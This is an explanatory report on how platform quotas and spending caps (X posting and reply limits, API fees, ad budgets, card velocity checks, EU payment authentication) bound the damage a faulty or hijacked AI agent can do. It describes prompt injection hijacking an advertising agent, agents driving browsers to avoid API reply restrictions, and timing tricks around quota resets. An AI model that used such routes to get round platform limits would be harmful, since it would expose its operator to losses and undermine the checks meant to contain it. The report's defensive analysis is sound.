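X did not announce the May change. heise's *X* dates it using an archived copy of the help page, which on 5 May still listed a limit of 2,400 posts for everyone. X says all these limits are meant to reduce strain on its systems and avoid outages. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* suggested that the change could be part of X's campaign against spam, and described it as an incentive to subscribe. Social Media Today also named both motives. Server load is probably not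 the whole explanation, because subscribers' posts use as much server capacity as anyone else's, though their fees may help to pay for that capacity.

Social Media Today expected little effect on ordinary users, since 80% of X's users never post and very few would want to send more than 200 replies in a day. But some people do reach the limit. In September 2026 Marcus Spears, an ESPN analyst and former American football player, published a screenshot of X's error message, which offered him higher limits if he subscribed. EssentiallySports' *WTF, Man!* pointed out that people in his job can easily write dozens of posts during a day of games. Microsoft gave up its mailbox limit after similar difficulty with its busiest honest customers, while X kept its limit and sells such users higher ones.

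It is not clear which subscription lifts the limit of 50 posts a day. Engadget mentions the cheapest, Basic, which starts at $3 a month, but heise points out that Basic comes without the checkmark, so on a strict reading its subscribers are still "unverified" and subject to the limit. X also does not clearly state how much a verified account may post. Its help page still gives the old figure of 2,400, which may now apply to subscribers or may be a leftover.

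If $3 did buy the old quota, it would allow 72,000 posts in a 30-day month. At that price a spammer would need to earn very little from each post to break even, although Social Media Today thinks the change makes flooding X too expensive for spammers. The change does more to limit someone who uses only free accounts, because they now need almost ten times as many accounts to make the same number of posts and replies. How much this limits them depends on what a new account costs.

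Other users also learn little about an account from X's trust tier. X no longer checks who is behind a checkmark, as heise notes, so the mark shows only that somebody is paying. An operator can buy the higher limit for an agent.

### What X lets programs do

X also restricts which kinds of action a program may take, and its API enforces some of these rules by rejecting forbidden requests. Since 23 February 2026, a program can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of X's developer changelog. X introduced the rule to reduce automated low-quality replies. It applies to the Free, Basic, Pro and pay-per-use plans but exempts enterprise customers and public utility apps, according to Cubbins, a technology reporter. Programs can still publish ordinary posts. X advises customers who need to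 reply without an invitation, for example in large-scale customer service, to consider enterprise access, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits*.

Under this rule, the number of replies an agent can post depends on how many people invite it to answer. If a faulty agent tries to answer every post that contains a certain word, X refuses its first uninvited reply, whereas a quota of 200 alone would let it bother 200 strangers. The rule doesn't stop two agents from answering each other if each reply mentions the other account, because each mention counts as an invitation. The exchange then ends only when the quota of 200 runs out, after about 33 minutes at six replies a minute. X may have closed this gap with the further restrictions it placed on automated mentions at the same time.

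A hijacked agent on an ordinary plan also can't use the API to mass-post replies under strangers' posts. It can still post to all of the account's followers, who are probably a better audience for an attacker who wants to exploit a known name.

X used to limit automated follows both per user and per program. In a 2024 version of its documentation, X allowed a program 400 follows a day for each user it acted for, but only 1,000 a day for all its users together. A program acting for five accounts could therefore make 1,000 follows a day instead of 2,000, and adding more accounts did not raise the limit. In April 2026, X removed follows, likes and quote posts from the API for all but enterprise customers.

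Posting through the API also costs money. X charges 1.5 cents for a post, 1 cent for an invited reply and 20 cents for a post that contains a link, so an agent that uses up the day's 50 posts costs its operator 75 cents, or $10 if every post has a link. Spreading 10,000 posts with links across 200 accounts still costs $2,000. The fee is therefore a better obstacle than the quota to a spammer who wants to send readers to a website, if the spammer uses the API.

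The fee also means that a faulty agent can run up a bill for its operator. X lets developers set a maximum for each billing period, but this is only a budget they choose themselves. X itself adds one safeguard by limiting automatic top-ups, if the developer has switched them on, to one every five minutes. With top-ups of $25, the example X uses, a runaway program can spend about $300 an hour. An agent that reads the same post repeatedly would spend far less, since X normally charges only once a day for each post.

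### Rules that depend on honesty or detection

X enforces other rules only after someone has broken them. X's *Automation rules* (2026) require written approval from X before anyone runs a bot that writes its replies with AI. The bot may reply only to people who have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, and only once per interaction. X also forbids automated likes, unsolicited automated direct messages, and running several accounts that do much the same thing. X's *Developer Guidelines* also require an automated account to carry a label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a person manages.

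An honest developer who follows these rules will build an agent that can do less damage when it goes wrong. For example, a limit of one reply per interaction would have prevented the repeated answers that Shapira and colleagues got from their email agent. However, according to X's *About automated account labels*, the person who runs a bot has to switch on its label, which then connects the bot's account to their own. A spammer who wants readers to take the bot for a person won't switch it on.

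An agent can also operate the website through a browser, as the AI Village agents did with Gmail. It then avoids the API's fee per post and its restriction on uninvited replies. X forbids this and threatens permanent suspension, but it first has to detect that a program is operating the browser. X does accept agents that use its API, and on 6 February, less than three weeks before it restricted replies, it announced a connector for them.

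### The accounts X removed in July 2026

In July 2026, five months after the reply rule took effect, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that X had found and removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. He said most of them were posting about artificial intelligence to gain followers and then get paid promotion deals from AI companies. He also said that 99.99% of spam on X is about money.

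X didn't publish how it had identified the accounts or how many it had removed by mistake. Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet* said it was unclear how X knew that chatbots were running them. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reported that one user told Bier that X had wrongly marked his account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. His complaint shows that errors occur but not how often.

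If all 42,000 accounts were unverified, they could have sent at most 8.4 million replies a day under the new limit. Nobody outside X knows how many they sent, or whether some of them were paying for a higher limit.

The number is small by X's own standards. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who studies bots, told Straight Arrow that it was probably "a tiny drop in the ocean", because Twitter used to suspend more accounts than that every week. In April 2026 Bier had claimed that X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). At that rate X would remove 42,000 in less than three and a half hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s X cracks down on 1.7 million spam bots* (2025) reported a much larger removal of reply-spam accounts, also without a published method. De Wolfe's *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over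 manipulation attempts* reported that an X executive told British members of parliament the company had suspended more than 800 million accounts in one year. That is about 1,500 a minute. These figures cover different kinds of account, and X may well have stopped many of the accounts before they posted anything, so the figures don't show whether people are seeing less spam.

Bier was more specific about one persistent spammer, who had changed methods 40 times in six months, or about once every four and a half days, each time after X had blocked the previous method. He put X's response time at 12 to 18 hours. In that time, each of the spammer's accounts can use most or all of its 200 replies, so each new method yields about a day's quota per account. A lower quota or a faster response reduces what the spammer gains from each change of method.

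Outsiders can hardly check any of this. X forbids developers from using its API to measure spam without permission, and from publishing research on rule-breaking without written consent. Twitter used to be more open. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that in October 2022 it gave a group of outside researchers the posts of six fake networks that it had traced to China and Iran. Such data confirmed the company's description in some cases but not in others. DiResta, who worked on these investigations, stresses that a network of 200,000 fake accounts may have posted for months without an audience.

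X claimed to have found a network of that size in August 2026. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 were posting against AI data centres. The 200 accounts are a better guide than the full 200,000 to the operator's activity on this subject.

### What other networks count

Threads, Bluesky and YouTube each use a different unit or counting key for their caps, according to their 2025 developer documentation. The caps may have changed since.

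Threads, Meta's network for short posts, allowed programs to publish 250 posts and 1,000 replies per profile in a rolling 24-hour period. These limits counted only posts and replies made through its API, so unlike on X, a program's posts didn't reduce the number the owner could make in the app.

Bluesky limited each account to 35,000 points a day and 5,000 an hour. Creating an item used three points, changing it two and deleting it one. Posts, likes and follows all drew on the same points, so an account could create up to 11,666 items a day in any mixture. Bluesky chose the number after looking at its most active human users.

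YouTube gave each developer's project a quota of 10,000 units a day. Posting a comment used 50 units, so a project could post up to 200 comments a day. The quota applied to the whole project, so a program that commented for a thousand users was still limited to 200 comments a day in total, unless Google granted it a larger quota.

| Service | Counted against | Daily maximum | Reached at six a minute |
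|---|---|---|---|
| X, unverified | account, on all devices | 50 posts | after 8 minutes |
| X, unverified | account, on all devices | 200 replies | after 33 minutes |
| Threads (2025) | profile, API only | 250 posts | after 42 minutes |
| Bluesky (2025) | account | 11,666 new items | never |
| YouTube (2025) | developer's project, API only | 200 comments | after 33 minutes |

The times assume that no limit over a shorter period stops the agent first. Bluesky's quota, like Microsoft's mailbox limit, would never stop an agent working at this speed.

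The networks also differ on labels. Since 30 October 2026, programs that post to Threads have been able to mark a post as made with AI, according to Meta's *Changelog*. The developer sets the mark, as on X.

### Slowing a message and stopping it

All these limits restrict how many posts an account can publish, but how many people see a post depends mostly on whether others share it and how the network ranks it. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, made the best-known attempt to limit sharing.

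WhatsApp users could once forward a message to 256 chats at a time. In 2018 the company cut the limit to 20 chats, and to five in India, and in January 2019 it made the limit five everywhere. It later reported that forwarding had fallen by 25% worldwide. In April 2020 it limited users to one chat at a time when forwarding messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more people. Within weeks WhatsApp reported a 70% drop in the number of such messages.

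These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside could check them. They compare forwarding before and after each change, with no group of users who kept the old limit. The second change also came in the first weeks of the pandemic, when messaging habits were changing anyway. The figures count forwards, not readers, and they leave out the new chain that starts when someone copies a text and pastes it into a new message.

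Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues tested the limit of five by simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They used data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia to map how shared members connected the groups, then simulated messages spreading through this network like an infection. Compared with the original limit of 256, the limit of five delayed the spread by up to two orders of magnitude, but a message that people were very eager to share still reached the entire network. The simulation covered public groups, which strangers can join through a link, so it is weaker evidence about private chats among family and friends.

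A simple calculation shows why the same limit can stop one message and only delay another. Let p be the share of recipients who forward a message and k the number of new people each of them reaches. On average, each recipient then passes the message to

R = p × k

new people. If R is below 1, each round of forwarding is smaller than the one before, and the message dies out. If R is above 1, the message keeps growing until it runs out of new people.

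Suppose a limit reduces k from 20 to 5. If 10% of recipients forward the message, R falls from 2 to 0.5, and the limit stops it. If 40% forward it, R falls from 8 to 2, and the message still spreads, but it takes about 20 rounds instead of seven to go from one person to a million. The delay is useful if somebody uses the time to publish a correction or remove the account that started the message. Otherwise, the same people get the message later.

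WhatsApp's limit applies to each forward rather than each day, so a person can forward a message to five chats and then to five more. Most people don't bother, which is why the limit works on them. An agent that can operate the app would need only a few seconds to repeat the process. Limits that rely on inconvenience are therefore weaker against agents than against people, although human recipients may still choose not to forward the agent's messages.

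X has started to restrict reach as well. According to Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* (November 2026), X's published code labels replies as spam if they arrive suspiciously fast under posts that didn't tag the replying account. For 30 days, X doesn't notify the recipient of the reply and keeps it out of the recommended feed. The reply stays up and presumably still counts toward the 200, but few people will see it. X doesn't publish the speed that triggers the label, and it exempts accounts that it trusts or that have enough followers. A hijacked agent on a large account would thus escape the label, and the operator of a small account can have the agent wait a minute or two before replying.

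## Limits on advertising spend

Advertising platforms limit spending rather than the number of messages. A business that wants to show an ad on Google or Facebook sets a budget, the platform enters the ad in automatic auctions, and the business pays for the resulting views or clicks. The daily budget is the average amount the advertiser wants to spend on a campaign per day. The advertiser may also be able to set an account spending limit, which caps the total across all campaigns. The platform may impose its own spending ceiling on an account, usually because the account is new or looks suspicious. Only this ceiling is a platform quota, because the advertiser, or an agent with the necessary permissions, can raise the other two limits at will.

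An agent that manages advertising usually needs permission to change budgets. Meta's *Budgets*, a page for developers updated in November 2025, shows how a program can use a single request to create an ad set (a group of ads that share an audience and budget) with a budget of $20 a day. Meta also limits how many requests a program may make, but this hardly limits spending, because one request can set a very large budget.

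In Meta's examples, the new ad set starts paused. An operator can use this as an approval step by letting the agent prepare campaigns and having a person switch them on. However, the paused status is a field in the request, so the operator has to make sure the agent can't change it.

Meta's account spending limit is harder for an agent to change. According to *About Meta's Ad Account Spending Limit*, a help page from the marketing software company Orbee, the limit is a lifetime total that only an account administrator can change, and ads pause when spending reaches it. An agent with a lesser role therefore can't edit the limit unless it can use an administrator's login, for example through a browser in which the owner is still signed in.

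### From a daily budget to a charge

According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can cost up to twice their daily budget on any one day and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month (30.4 is the average number of days in a month). At these limits, a campaign with a $100 daily budget can cost $200 in a day and $3,040 in a month. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* explains that Google spends more on days when it expects more clicks and less on others, and that advertisers can't opt out.

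A campaign that spent $200 every day would reach its monthly limit on the 16th day and stop until the limit reset on the first of the next month (Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*). As with a mail quota that resets at midnight, a campaign can spend heavily on both sides of the reset. If it spent almost nothing in the first half of one month, it could spend $200 a day for the last 15 days of that month and the first 15 days of the next, a total of $6,000 in 30 days.

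Campaigns in which the advertiser pays only for conversions, such as completed purchases, have no daily spending limit, so in principle an average daily budget of $100 allows $3,040 of spending in one day. Spending on a campaign that runs only on weekdays can also reach $3,040 in a month, although its owner might expect about $2,200 for 22 working days.

Google sometimes detects too late that a campaign has reached its spending limit. In one of Google's examples, a campaign with a $20 daily limit receives $23 worth of clicks, and Google covers the extra $3. This protects the advertiser, but if the ad is a scam, the extra people have still clicked on it.

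Changing a daily budget in the middle of a month raises the maximum a campaign can spend that month. In Google's example, an advertiser budgets $10 a day for the first 15 days of September and $20 a day for the rest. The campaign may spend $300, a full month's budget at $10 a day, in the first half, and another 15 × $20 = $300 after the change. The month can therefore cost $600, although the daily budgets add up to $450.

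This rule could be expensive if an agent adjusts budgets often. Suppose it raises a $100 budget to $101 on the 16th. The campaign may already have spent $3,000, and it may now spend another 15 × $101 = $1,515. If the agent made a change this small every day, the month could cost almost $6,000. These figures assume that Google applies its published rule literally, but it may treat very small changes differently.

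Meta's ceiling covers a week instead of a month, and is seven times the daily budget, or $700 for a budget of $100 a day. Meta's pages give different figures for how far spending on a single day can exceed the budget. The page that shows how to set budgets still gives 25%, but *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, updated a month earlier, gives 75%. The higher figure matches a notice to advertisers that Jon Loomer Digital, a site about Meta advertising, quoted when Meta was introducing the change. An operator with a $100 daily budget should therefore allow for spending of $175 in a day.

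An advertiser can also let the ad sets in a campaign share up to 20% of their budgets. An ad set with a $100 daily budget can then spend at most (100 + 20) × 1.75 = $210 in a day and 120 × 7 = $840 in a week. Sharing moves money between ad sets, so it should not raise the campaign's total spend.

Meta's week runs from Sunday to Saturday, according to the software company Zenvia. An ad set could therefore spend $175 a day from Wednesday to Saturday and again from Sunday to Wednesday, for a total of $1,400 in eight days.

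OpenAI, which now also sells advertising, combines Google's daily rule with Meta's weekly one. According to OpenAI's *Daily budgets*, a campaign can spend up to twice its daily budget in a day and up to seven times its daily budget in a week. The table shows the most that one campaign, or one ad set on Meta, can spend with an unchanged daily budget of $100.

| Platform | Largest day | Largest week | Largest month of 31 days |
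|---|---|---|---|
| Google, most campaigns | $200 | $1,400 | $3,040 |
| Google, paying for conversions | $3,040 | $3,040 | $3,040 |
| Meta, without budget sharing | $175 | $700 | $3,500 |
| OpenAI | $200 | $700 | $3,500 |

The monthly figure for Meta and OpenAI is higher than 31 × $100 because a month can include parts of five weeks, and four days are enough to spend a week's $700. These maxima apply to a single budget, and an agent that can create campaigns can create ten, each with its own budget.

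### What a mistaken budget can cost

Meta's API takes amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so a daily budget of $100 is sent as 10000. Suppose that on a Friday evening an agent converts dollars to cents twice and sends 1000000. The ad set now has a daily budget of $10,000 and can spend up to $17,500 a day. By Monday morning, 60 hours later, it has run on four calendar days and may have spent $70,000, if the audience is large enough to absorb that much advertising. The correct budget would have allowed $700 at most. Meta's weekly maximum doesn't prevent this, because it is a multiple of the mistaken budget and the weekend falls into two different weeks.

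The agent can make this mistake in a second, and the ads keep running after someone switches the agent off, so t in the formula for the maximum has to run until somebody corrects the budget. An agent can also schedule spending for later. Meta lets advertisers schedule up to 50 periods of high demand per campaign, each at least three hours long, in which the budget may rise to eight times its normal level. Someone who stops a faulty agent therefore has to check for scheduled increases as well as the current budget.

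On OpenAI's platform, even a quick correction doesn't fully undo the error that day, because OpenAI bases the day's maximum on the highest budget active at any point during the day. If an agent sets a daily budget of $10,000 and a person changes it back to $100 a minute later, the maximum for that day stays at $20,000. The weekly limit does adjust to the corrected budget, in proportion to the time left until Sunday night. So if the correction comes on a Monday morning, the campaign could still spend up to about $700 that day, instead of $200.

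### Ceilings on new and distrusted accounts

On Meta, the platform's own spending limit would have reduced the loss from the error. Jon Loomer Digital's *Is a Daily Spending Limit stopping your ads from delivering?* mentions frequent reports of new advertisers who can spend only $50 a day. With that limit, the mistaken budget would cost at most $200 over the weekend. Meta doesn't seem to publish the limit, so advertisers have to infer it from where their spending stops each day.

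Universal Ads, a service for buying video advertising, does publish its starting limit. According to its *Daily Spend Limits*, new advertisers can spend $1,000 a day, and the amount rises with successful payments and steady spending. The limit covers all campaigns and accounts in an organisation, so an agent can't raise it by creating more of either. It resets at midnight Eastern time. At the starting limit, an organisation could spend at most $4,000 over the same four calendar days.

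Meta may limit spending by accounts that are new, have broken its rules, or run ads that are of low quality or draw complaints from users (Jon Loomer Digital). Established accounts may also have a limit. *Budget, finance & payments*, an unofficial copy of a Meta guide, describes a daily limit on every account that depends on the account's spending and is meant "to help protect against fraud". The copy is undated and still gives the old figure of 25% for daily overspending, so Meta may have changed this rule as well.

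A ceiling can also hide a mistake in the budget. According to Jon Loomer Digital, Meta advises advertisers to set the budget they want, even if it is above their ceiling. An agent's mistaken budget of $10,000 would cost only $50 a day at first, and the owner might see nothing wrong in the bills. Spending would then rise as Meta raised the ceiling, without any further action by the agent.

Google caps daily spending for accounts that have not completed its advertiser verification, or whose ads or behaviour look suspicious. The cap overrides campaign budgets, and ads stop when spending reaches it and start again the next day. To have the cap removed, the advertiser may have to submit documents about its identity and organisation. Google usually reviews these within about a week and may then remove the cap within one business day.

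A freeze is stricter because the ads don't resume the next day. Google may pause an account that hasn't completed a required verification or that it needs to investigate. It may also pause other accounts that use the same payment method, and any new ones the advertiser tries to open. If the problem is with the payment method, the advertiser may have to find a code in the record of a small temporary charge, according to Google's *Billing and payment suspensions*. An agent without access to the bank or card statement can't do this, so a person has to find the code before spending can continue.

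### Unpaid bills and fraudulent ads

Some ceilings chiefly protect the platform from advertisers who don't pay. The clearest case is the limit described in Google's *About direct debit daily spending limits*, which applies to accounts in the euro payments area that pay by bank debit. The ceiling may ease as payments clear, and in some cases lasts about eight weeks. Consumers in this area usually have eight weeks to reclaim a direct debit without giving a reason, which may explain the period. Replacing the bank account with a credit card reduces Google's risk of not being paid, though it doesn't change the ads. The switch usually removes the ceiling within five business days.

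Google also gives some customers a credit limit. According to Google's *Manage your credit limit*, it is the largest amount a customer may owe at one time, counted over all accounts in the same payment profile. Total spending up to any date is therefore at most

credit limit + payments made so far

A customer with a limit of $5,000 who settles the bill every week can spend $5,000 every week for as long as the payments continue. The limit restrains an agent only when its operator falls behind on payments, regardless of what the ads are for. Google may also raise the limit for a customer with a good payment record.

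A swindler with a working card can build up a good payment record too. In *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, Gurley and Allen (2026) explain why platforms bear more of the cost of unpaid bills than of swindled users. They point out that a shop pays a fee when a customer disputes a purchase, but an advertising platform faces such a dispute only when someone contests the charge for the advertising itself. If a user buys a counterfeit watch through an ad, the dispute is with the seller. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, commissioned the report from the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation of people who work on online safety. The report draws on ten one-hour interviews with seven former platform employees, held in 2025.

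The interviewees gave reasons for platforms to act against fraudulent advertisers despite the revenue they bring in. Users who have lost money through an ad use the platform less, and advertisers leave a platform they don't trust. But these losses come later, while the revenue from a fraudulent advertiser comes immediately. Checking an advertiser's identity costs about a dollar, according to one interviewee, and platforms lose more when honest advertisers give up because they have to prove who they are.

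The same concern makes platforms slow to restrict new accounts that suddenly spend a lot, as a shop that has just opened its website may do. Interviewees also said platforms need stronger evidence to freeze payments than to take lighter measures. They recommended a delay between opening an account and reaching a large audience, and a low starting ceiling has much the same effect. The interviews were with only seven people, all of whom had left their companies, so they can't show how platforms set their ceilings today, and they didn't cover specific amounts.

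Some fraud would be possible even under the lowest spending limit. One interviewee with six years of experience said that illegal sellers want "1000 highly targeted views in 10 minutes" and then disappear. At an assumed price of five cents a view, 1,000 views would cost $50, the daily limit that many new Meta advertisers report.

### Counting views instead of money

Google's limit on impressions, the number of times an ad appears, does more to address harm to users. Google's *Our new policy to help guide advertisers and build trust with users* (2023) introduced the limit as a "get-to-know-you period" for unfamiliar advertisers. It first covered ads that mention a brand whose connection with the advertiser is unclear, such as an ad that appears to come from an airline's customer service but leads somewhere else.

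Google's *Limited ad serving* lists what exempts an advertiser from the limit, including the account's maturity, its record of following the rules, users' reports and identity verification. Payment history isn't on the list, so paying on time is not an obvious way around the limit. Google extended the limit to YouTube from September 2024. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2026), Google began extending it in June 2026 to searches that often lead to bad experiences with ads, and this rollout will take until 2028.

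Google doesn't publish how many impressions an unfamiliar advertiser gets, so outsiders can't calculate the maximum. The limit also covers only certain kinds of ad, so it would probably never affect a faulty agent that overspends on harmless ads for its owner's shoe shop.

### Hijacked advertising accounts

Someone who hijacks an established advertising account gets its higher spending limit, much as with a mail account's sending limit, and also gets its payment card. The interviewees told Gurley and Allen that fraudsters look for inconspicuous accounts that have advertised before, such as that of a musician who bought ads years ago. The fraudster advertises to the musician's fans at the musician's expense until the owner or the platform notices. Large companies are less attractive because they watch their accounts more closely.

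An agent that manages a small firm's advertising gives a hijacker a similar opportunity, especially if the owner has stopped looking at the account. The hijacker doesn't need the password if a prompt injection works on the agent. Many of the warning signs that interviewees mentioned would be missing, because a hijacked agent keeps the same internet address, device, email address and card. A sudden increase in spending would still show, but a patient hijacker could avoid that by leaving the budget alone and replacing only the ads.

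Platforms may restrict an account while they work out who owns it, but the interviewees said that the queue for these reviews can be long and that fraudulent spending may continue in the meantime. The bank that issued the card may step in earlier under its own fraud rules.

### When the platform earns from the spending

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave a selective picture and that the estimate was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads.

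Reuters also reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged likely scammers higher prices to discourage them. If the price of a view doubles, a scammer's $1,000 reaches half as many people, so the measure reduces harm as long as the scammer doesn't raise the budget. But Meta still receives the $1,000, whereas with a $50 spending limit it would receive at most $50.

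Because of this difference, platforms probably enforce ceilings most firmly on advertisers who may not pay, since those ceilings save the platforms money. Where the advertiser pays and the users lose, a ceiling costs the platform revenue, and in the worst case Gurley and Allen describe, the largest advertisers are themselves fraudsters. The interviewees wanted platforms to disclose how much they earn from ads that break their rules. They also wanted platforms to show regulators how their definitions of fraud had changed, so that a platform couldn't improve its figures by narrowing the definition. In Britain, the Online Safety Act already requires many of the largest services to take proportionate steps against fraudulent advertising, and Ofcom published a draft code of practice for consultation alongside the report in July 2026.

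## Payment velocity checks and caps on agent purchases

An agent with a card number can shop as well as advertise, and several companies can refuse each payment. They use velocity checks, rules that react when a card, device or customer makes too many payments or spends too much in a short time. A $500 card limit also lets the owner know how much money an agent can lose with the card, which a limit on emails does not.

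### Who counts what

Suppose an agent orders headphones for $60 from an online shop. The shop sends the card details to its payment processor, a company that handles card payments for many shops. The processor passes the details to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards them to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or declines the payment within a few seconds.

| Company | What it can count | What it can do at a threshold |
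|---|---|---|
| Shop | attempts and declines on its own site, cards per device | stop the checkout, hold the order |
| Processor | the same, across all the shops it serves | refuse to forward the payment, review it by hand, ask for proof of identity |
| Card network | payments on one card across shops, and on many cards across banks | warn the issuing bank about the risk |
| Issuing bank | attempts, declines and total value on its own cards | decline, ask the cardholder to confirm, block the card |

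If an agent buys one item from each of 20 shops in ten minutes, every shop receives one ordinary order. Only the network and the issuing bank can tell that the card has made 20 payments. If a thief tries 20 stolen cards from 20 banks at one shop, each bank receives a single payment, but the shop can count 20 cards on one device.

The thief in this example is testing cards. People who buy stolen card numbers don't know which ones still work, so they try each with a small payment. A limit on value would rarely stop them, because the amounts are tiny and many of the payments fail, so velocity rules usually count attempts, including declined ones, as well as the amount spent.

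### Five attempts or $500 in an hour

Take a bank that allows at most five attempts and $500 of approved payments on a card in any rolling hour. An agent then uses the card eight times:

| Time | Payment | Attempts in the last hour | Total if approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $120 | 1 | $120 | approve |
| 10:10 | $200 | 2 | $320 | approve |
| 10:20 | $250 | 3 | $570 | decline: over $500 |
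| 10:25 | $90 | 4 | $410 | approve |
| 10:30 | $50 | 5 | $460 | approve |
| 10:35 | $20 | 6 | $480 | decline: sixth attempt |
| 11:05 | $20 | 6 | $360 | decline: sixth attempt |
| 11:22 | $20 | 5 | $160 | approve |

The bank declines two payments of $20 although the card still has room for them under the $500 limit. Declined attempts count too, so an agent that retries every minute after a refusal stays above five attempts in the last hour and remains locked out until it pauses for most of an hour.

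Over a 60-hour weekend, this rule would still let an unattended agent spend $30,000 (60 × $500). If the agent buys only $20 items, the limit on attempts holds it to $100 an hour, or $6,000. A further limit of $1,000 in any rolling 24 hours would lower both totals to $3,000. The hourly rule is mainly useful against a thief who wants to empty a card before the owner notices.

### A limit that waits for a person

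European law sets a limit that depends on when the payer last approved a payment. For most electronic payments, banks and other payment providers must apply strong customer authentication, which requires the payer to prove their identity with at least two kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the provider must also show the payer the amount and the recipient, and any change to either cancels the approval. A hijacked agent therefore can't use approval for a €20 payment to a bookshop to send €2,000 somewhere else.

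The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets providers skip this step for some small payments. A remote payment, such as an online purchase, may be at most €30, and the provider must check that earlier remote payments since the last authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in a shop, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments. Amendments in 2022 and 2023 did not change these figures.

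The value rules cover only earlier payments, so the last payment can take the total above €100 or €150. For example, an agent could make three purchases of €30 and one of €10, exactly €100 in total, and then a fifth of €30. The rule for the number of remote payments also covers only earlier ones, so on a literal reading it allows six. The table shows the largest totals the wording allows. Providers may be stricter, for example by including the current payment in the count.

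| Payment | Largest single payment | Largest total if the provider counts value | Largest total if it counts payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, EU | €30 | €130 | €180 |
| Contactless, EU | €50 | €200 | €250 |
| Remote, UK | £25 | £110 | £150 |

The British figures follow from the £85 cumulative limit in *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021), a rule of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms in Britain.

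Limiting the number of payments allows a larger total than limiting their value, but it works better against an agent that repeats a very small purchase. If each purchase is 50 cents, the payer has to approve the seventh, after €3 of spending. If the provider limits total value instead, the agent can make 201 purchases before it reaches the limit.

All the quotas described so far renew with time, but this one renews only when the payer authenticates. If the provider uses no other exemption, an unattended agent can spend at most €130 or €180 online, however long its owner is away. But if the owner authenticates one payment a day, the agent can spend up to €130 between authentications, or €3,900 in 30 days.

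In practice the bound is looser because the European Commission's regulation has other exemptions. Providers with low fraud rates can skip authentication for larger payments, up to €500 at the lowest fraud rates, if a real-time analysis finds little risk. This exemption has no cumulative limit. A payer can also put a shop on a list of trusted recipients. Changing the list requires authentication, but paying a shop on it doesn't, and the exemption sets no maximum amount. Companies can use dedicated payment processes without authenticating each payment if the authorities consider these processes secure enough. A business that gives its agent access to such a process has to rely on its own bank's limits.

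The rules are also less clear about which payments count toward the same limit than about the amounts. The contactless limits apply per payment instrument, so a person with two cards has two allowances. The limits for remote payments apply to "the payer". In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, a bank asked whether this meant the account holder and authorised users together or each of them separately, and whether card payments and bank transfers shared a count. Someone with accounts at three banks probably has three allowances in any case, since each bank can count only the payments it handles.

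The regulation also includes a velocity check on failures, which requires the provider to block further attempts, temporarily or permanently, after at most five consecutive failed authentications. This stops an agent that guesses codes, but it can also lock out the owner of an agent that keeps entering an old password by mistake.

### What the reform would change

The EU is replacing these rules. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025, and the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)*. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and as of mid-November the European Parliament had yet to adopt the text, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). If the EU published it in January 2027, it would apply from about November 2028.

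The April 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves the €30 and €100 limits to new technical standards, which the European Banking Authority will draft. The authority can base exemptions on fraud risk, the amount, how often payments recur, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. Most of the technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force, according to PwC Legal (2026).

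The new regulation itself would require every provider to let customers set a spending limit, either per payment or for a period. The bank would have to refuse any payment that exceeded the limit, and couldn't change the limit on its own. Such a limit is partly a budget and partly a quota, because the customer chooses the amount but the bank enforces it. A customer raising the limit remotely would have to authenticate, and the bank would have to notify them of the request immediately. The increase would take effect only after four hours.

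This would make the limit much harder for an agent to change than a number in its own instructions. If a hijacked agent persuades its owner at noon to raise the limit from €200 to €2,000, the owner has until four o'clock to reconsider. Customers may shorten or opt out of the delay, and the same delay applies to that change, but an owner who opted out months ago no longer has this protection.

The compromise text would also make the payment provider that skips authentication pay for fraud. The payer would bear no loss from an unauthorised payment if either side's provider had used an exemption from authentication, unless the payer acted fraudulently. If the shop's provider had used the exemption, it would have to compensate the payer's provider.

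It is less clear who pays when an agent is at fault. Under the Council's text, a payment is unauthorised if a third party initiates or changes it without the customer's consent. That fits a thief with a stolen password, but a hijacked agent may have the owner's valid permission to pay. An agent that buys the wrong thing probably fits the definition even less. *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, published in the Solicitors Journal in February 2026, noted the lack of specific guidance on liability for payments by AI agents.

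### Caps built for agents

Since 2025, companies have also published rules for purchases by agents. The simplest cap is in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets people buy from shops inside ChatGPT. According to xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe developed the protocol, and Meta now helps maintain it.

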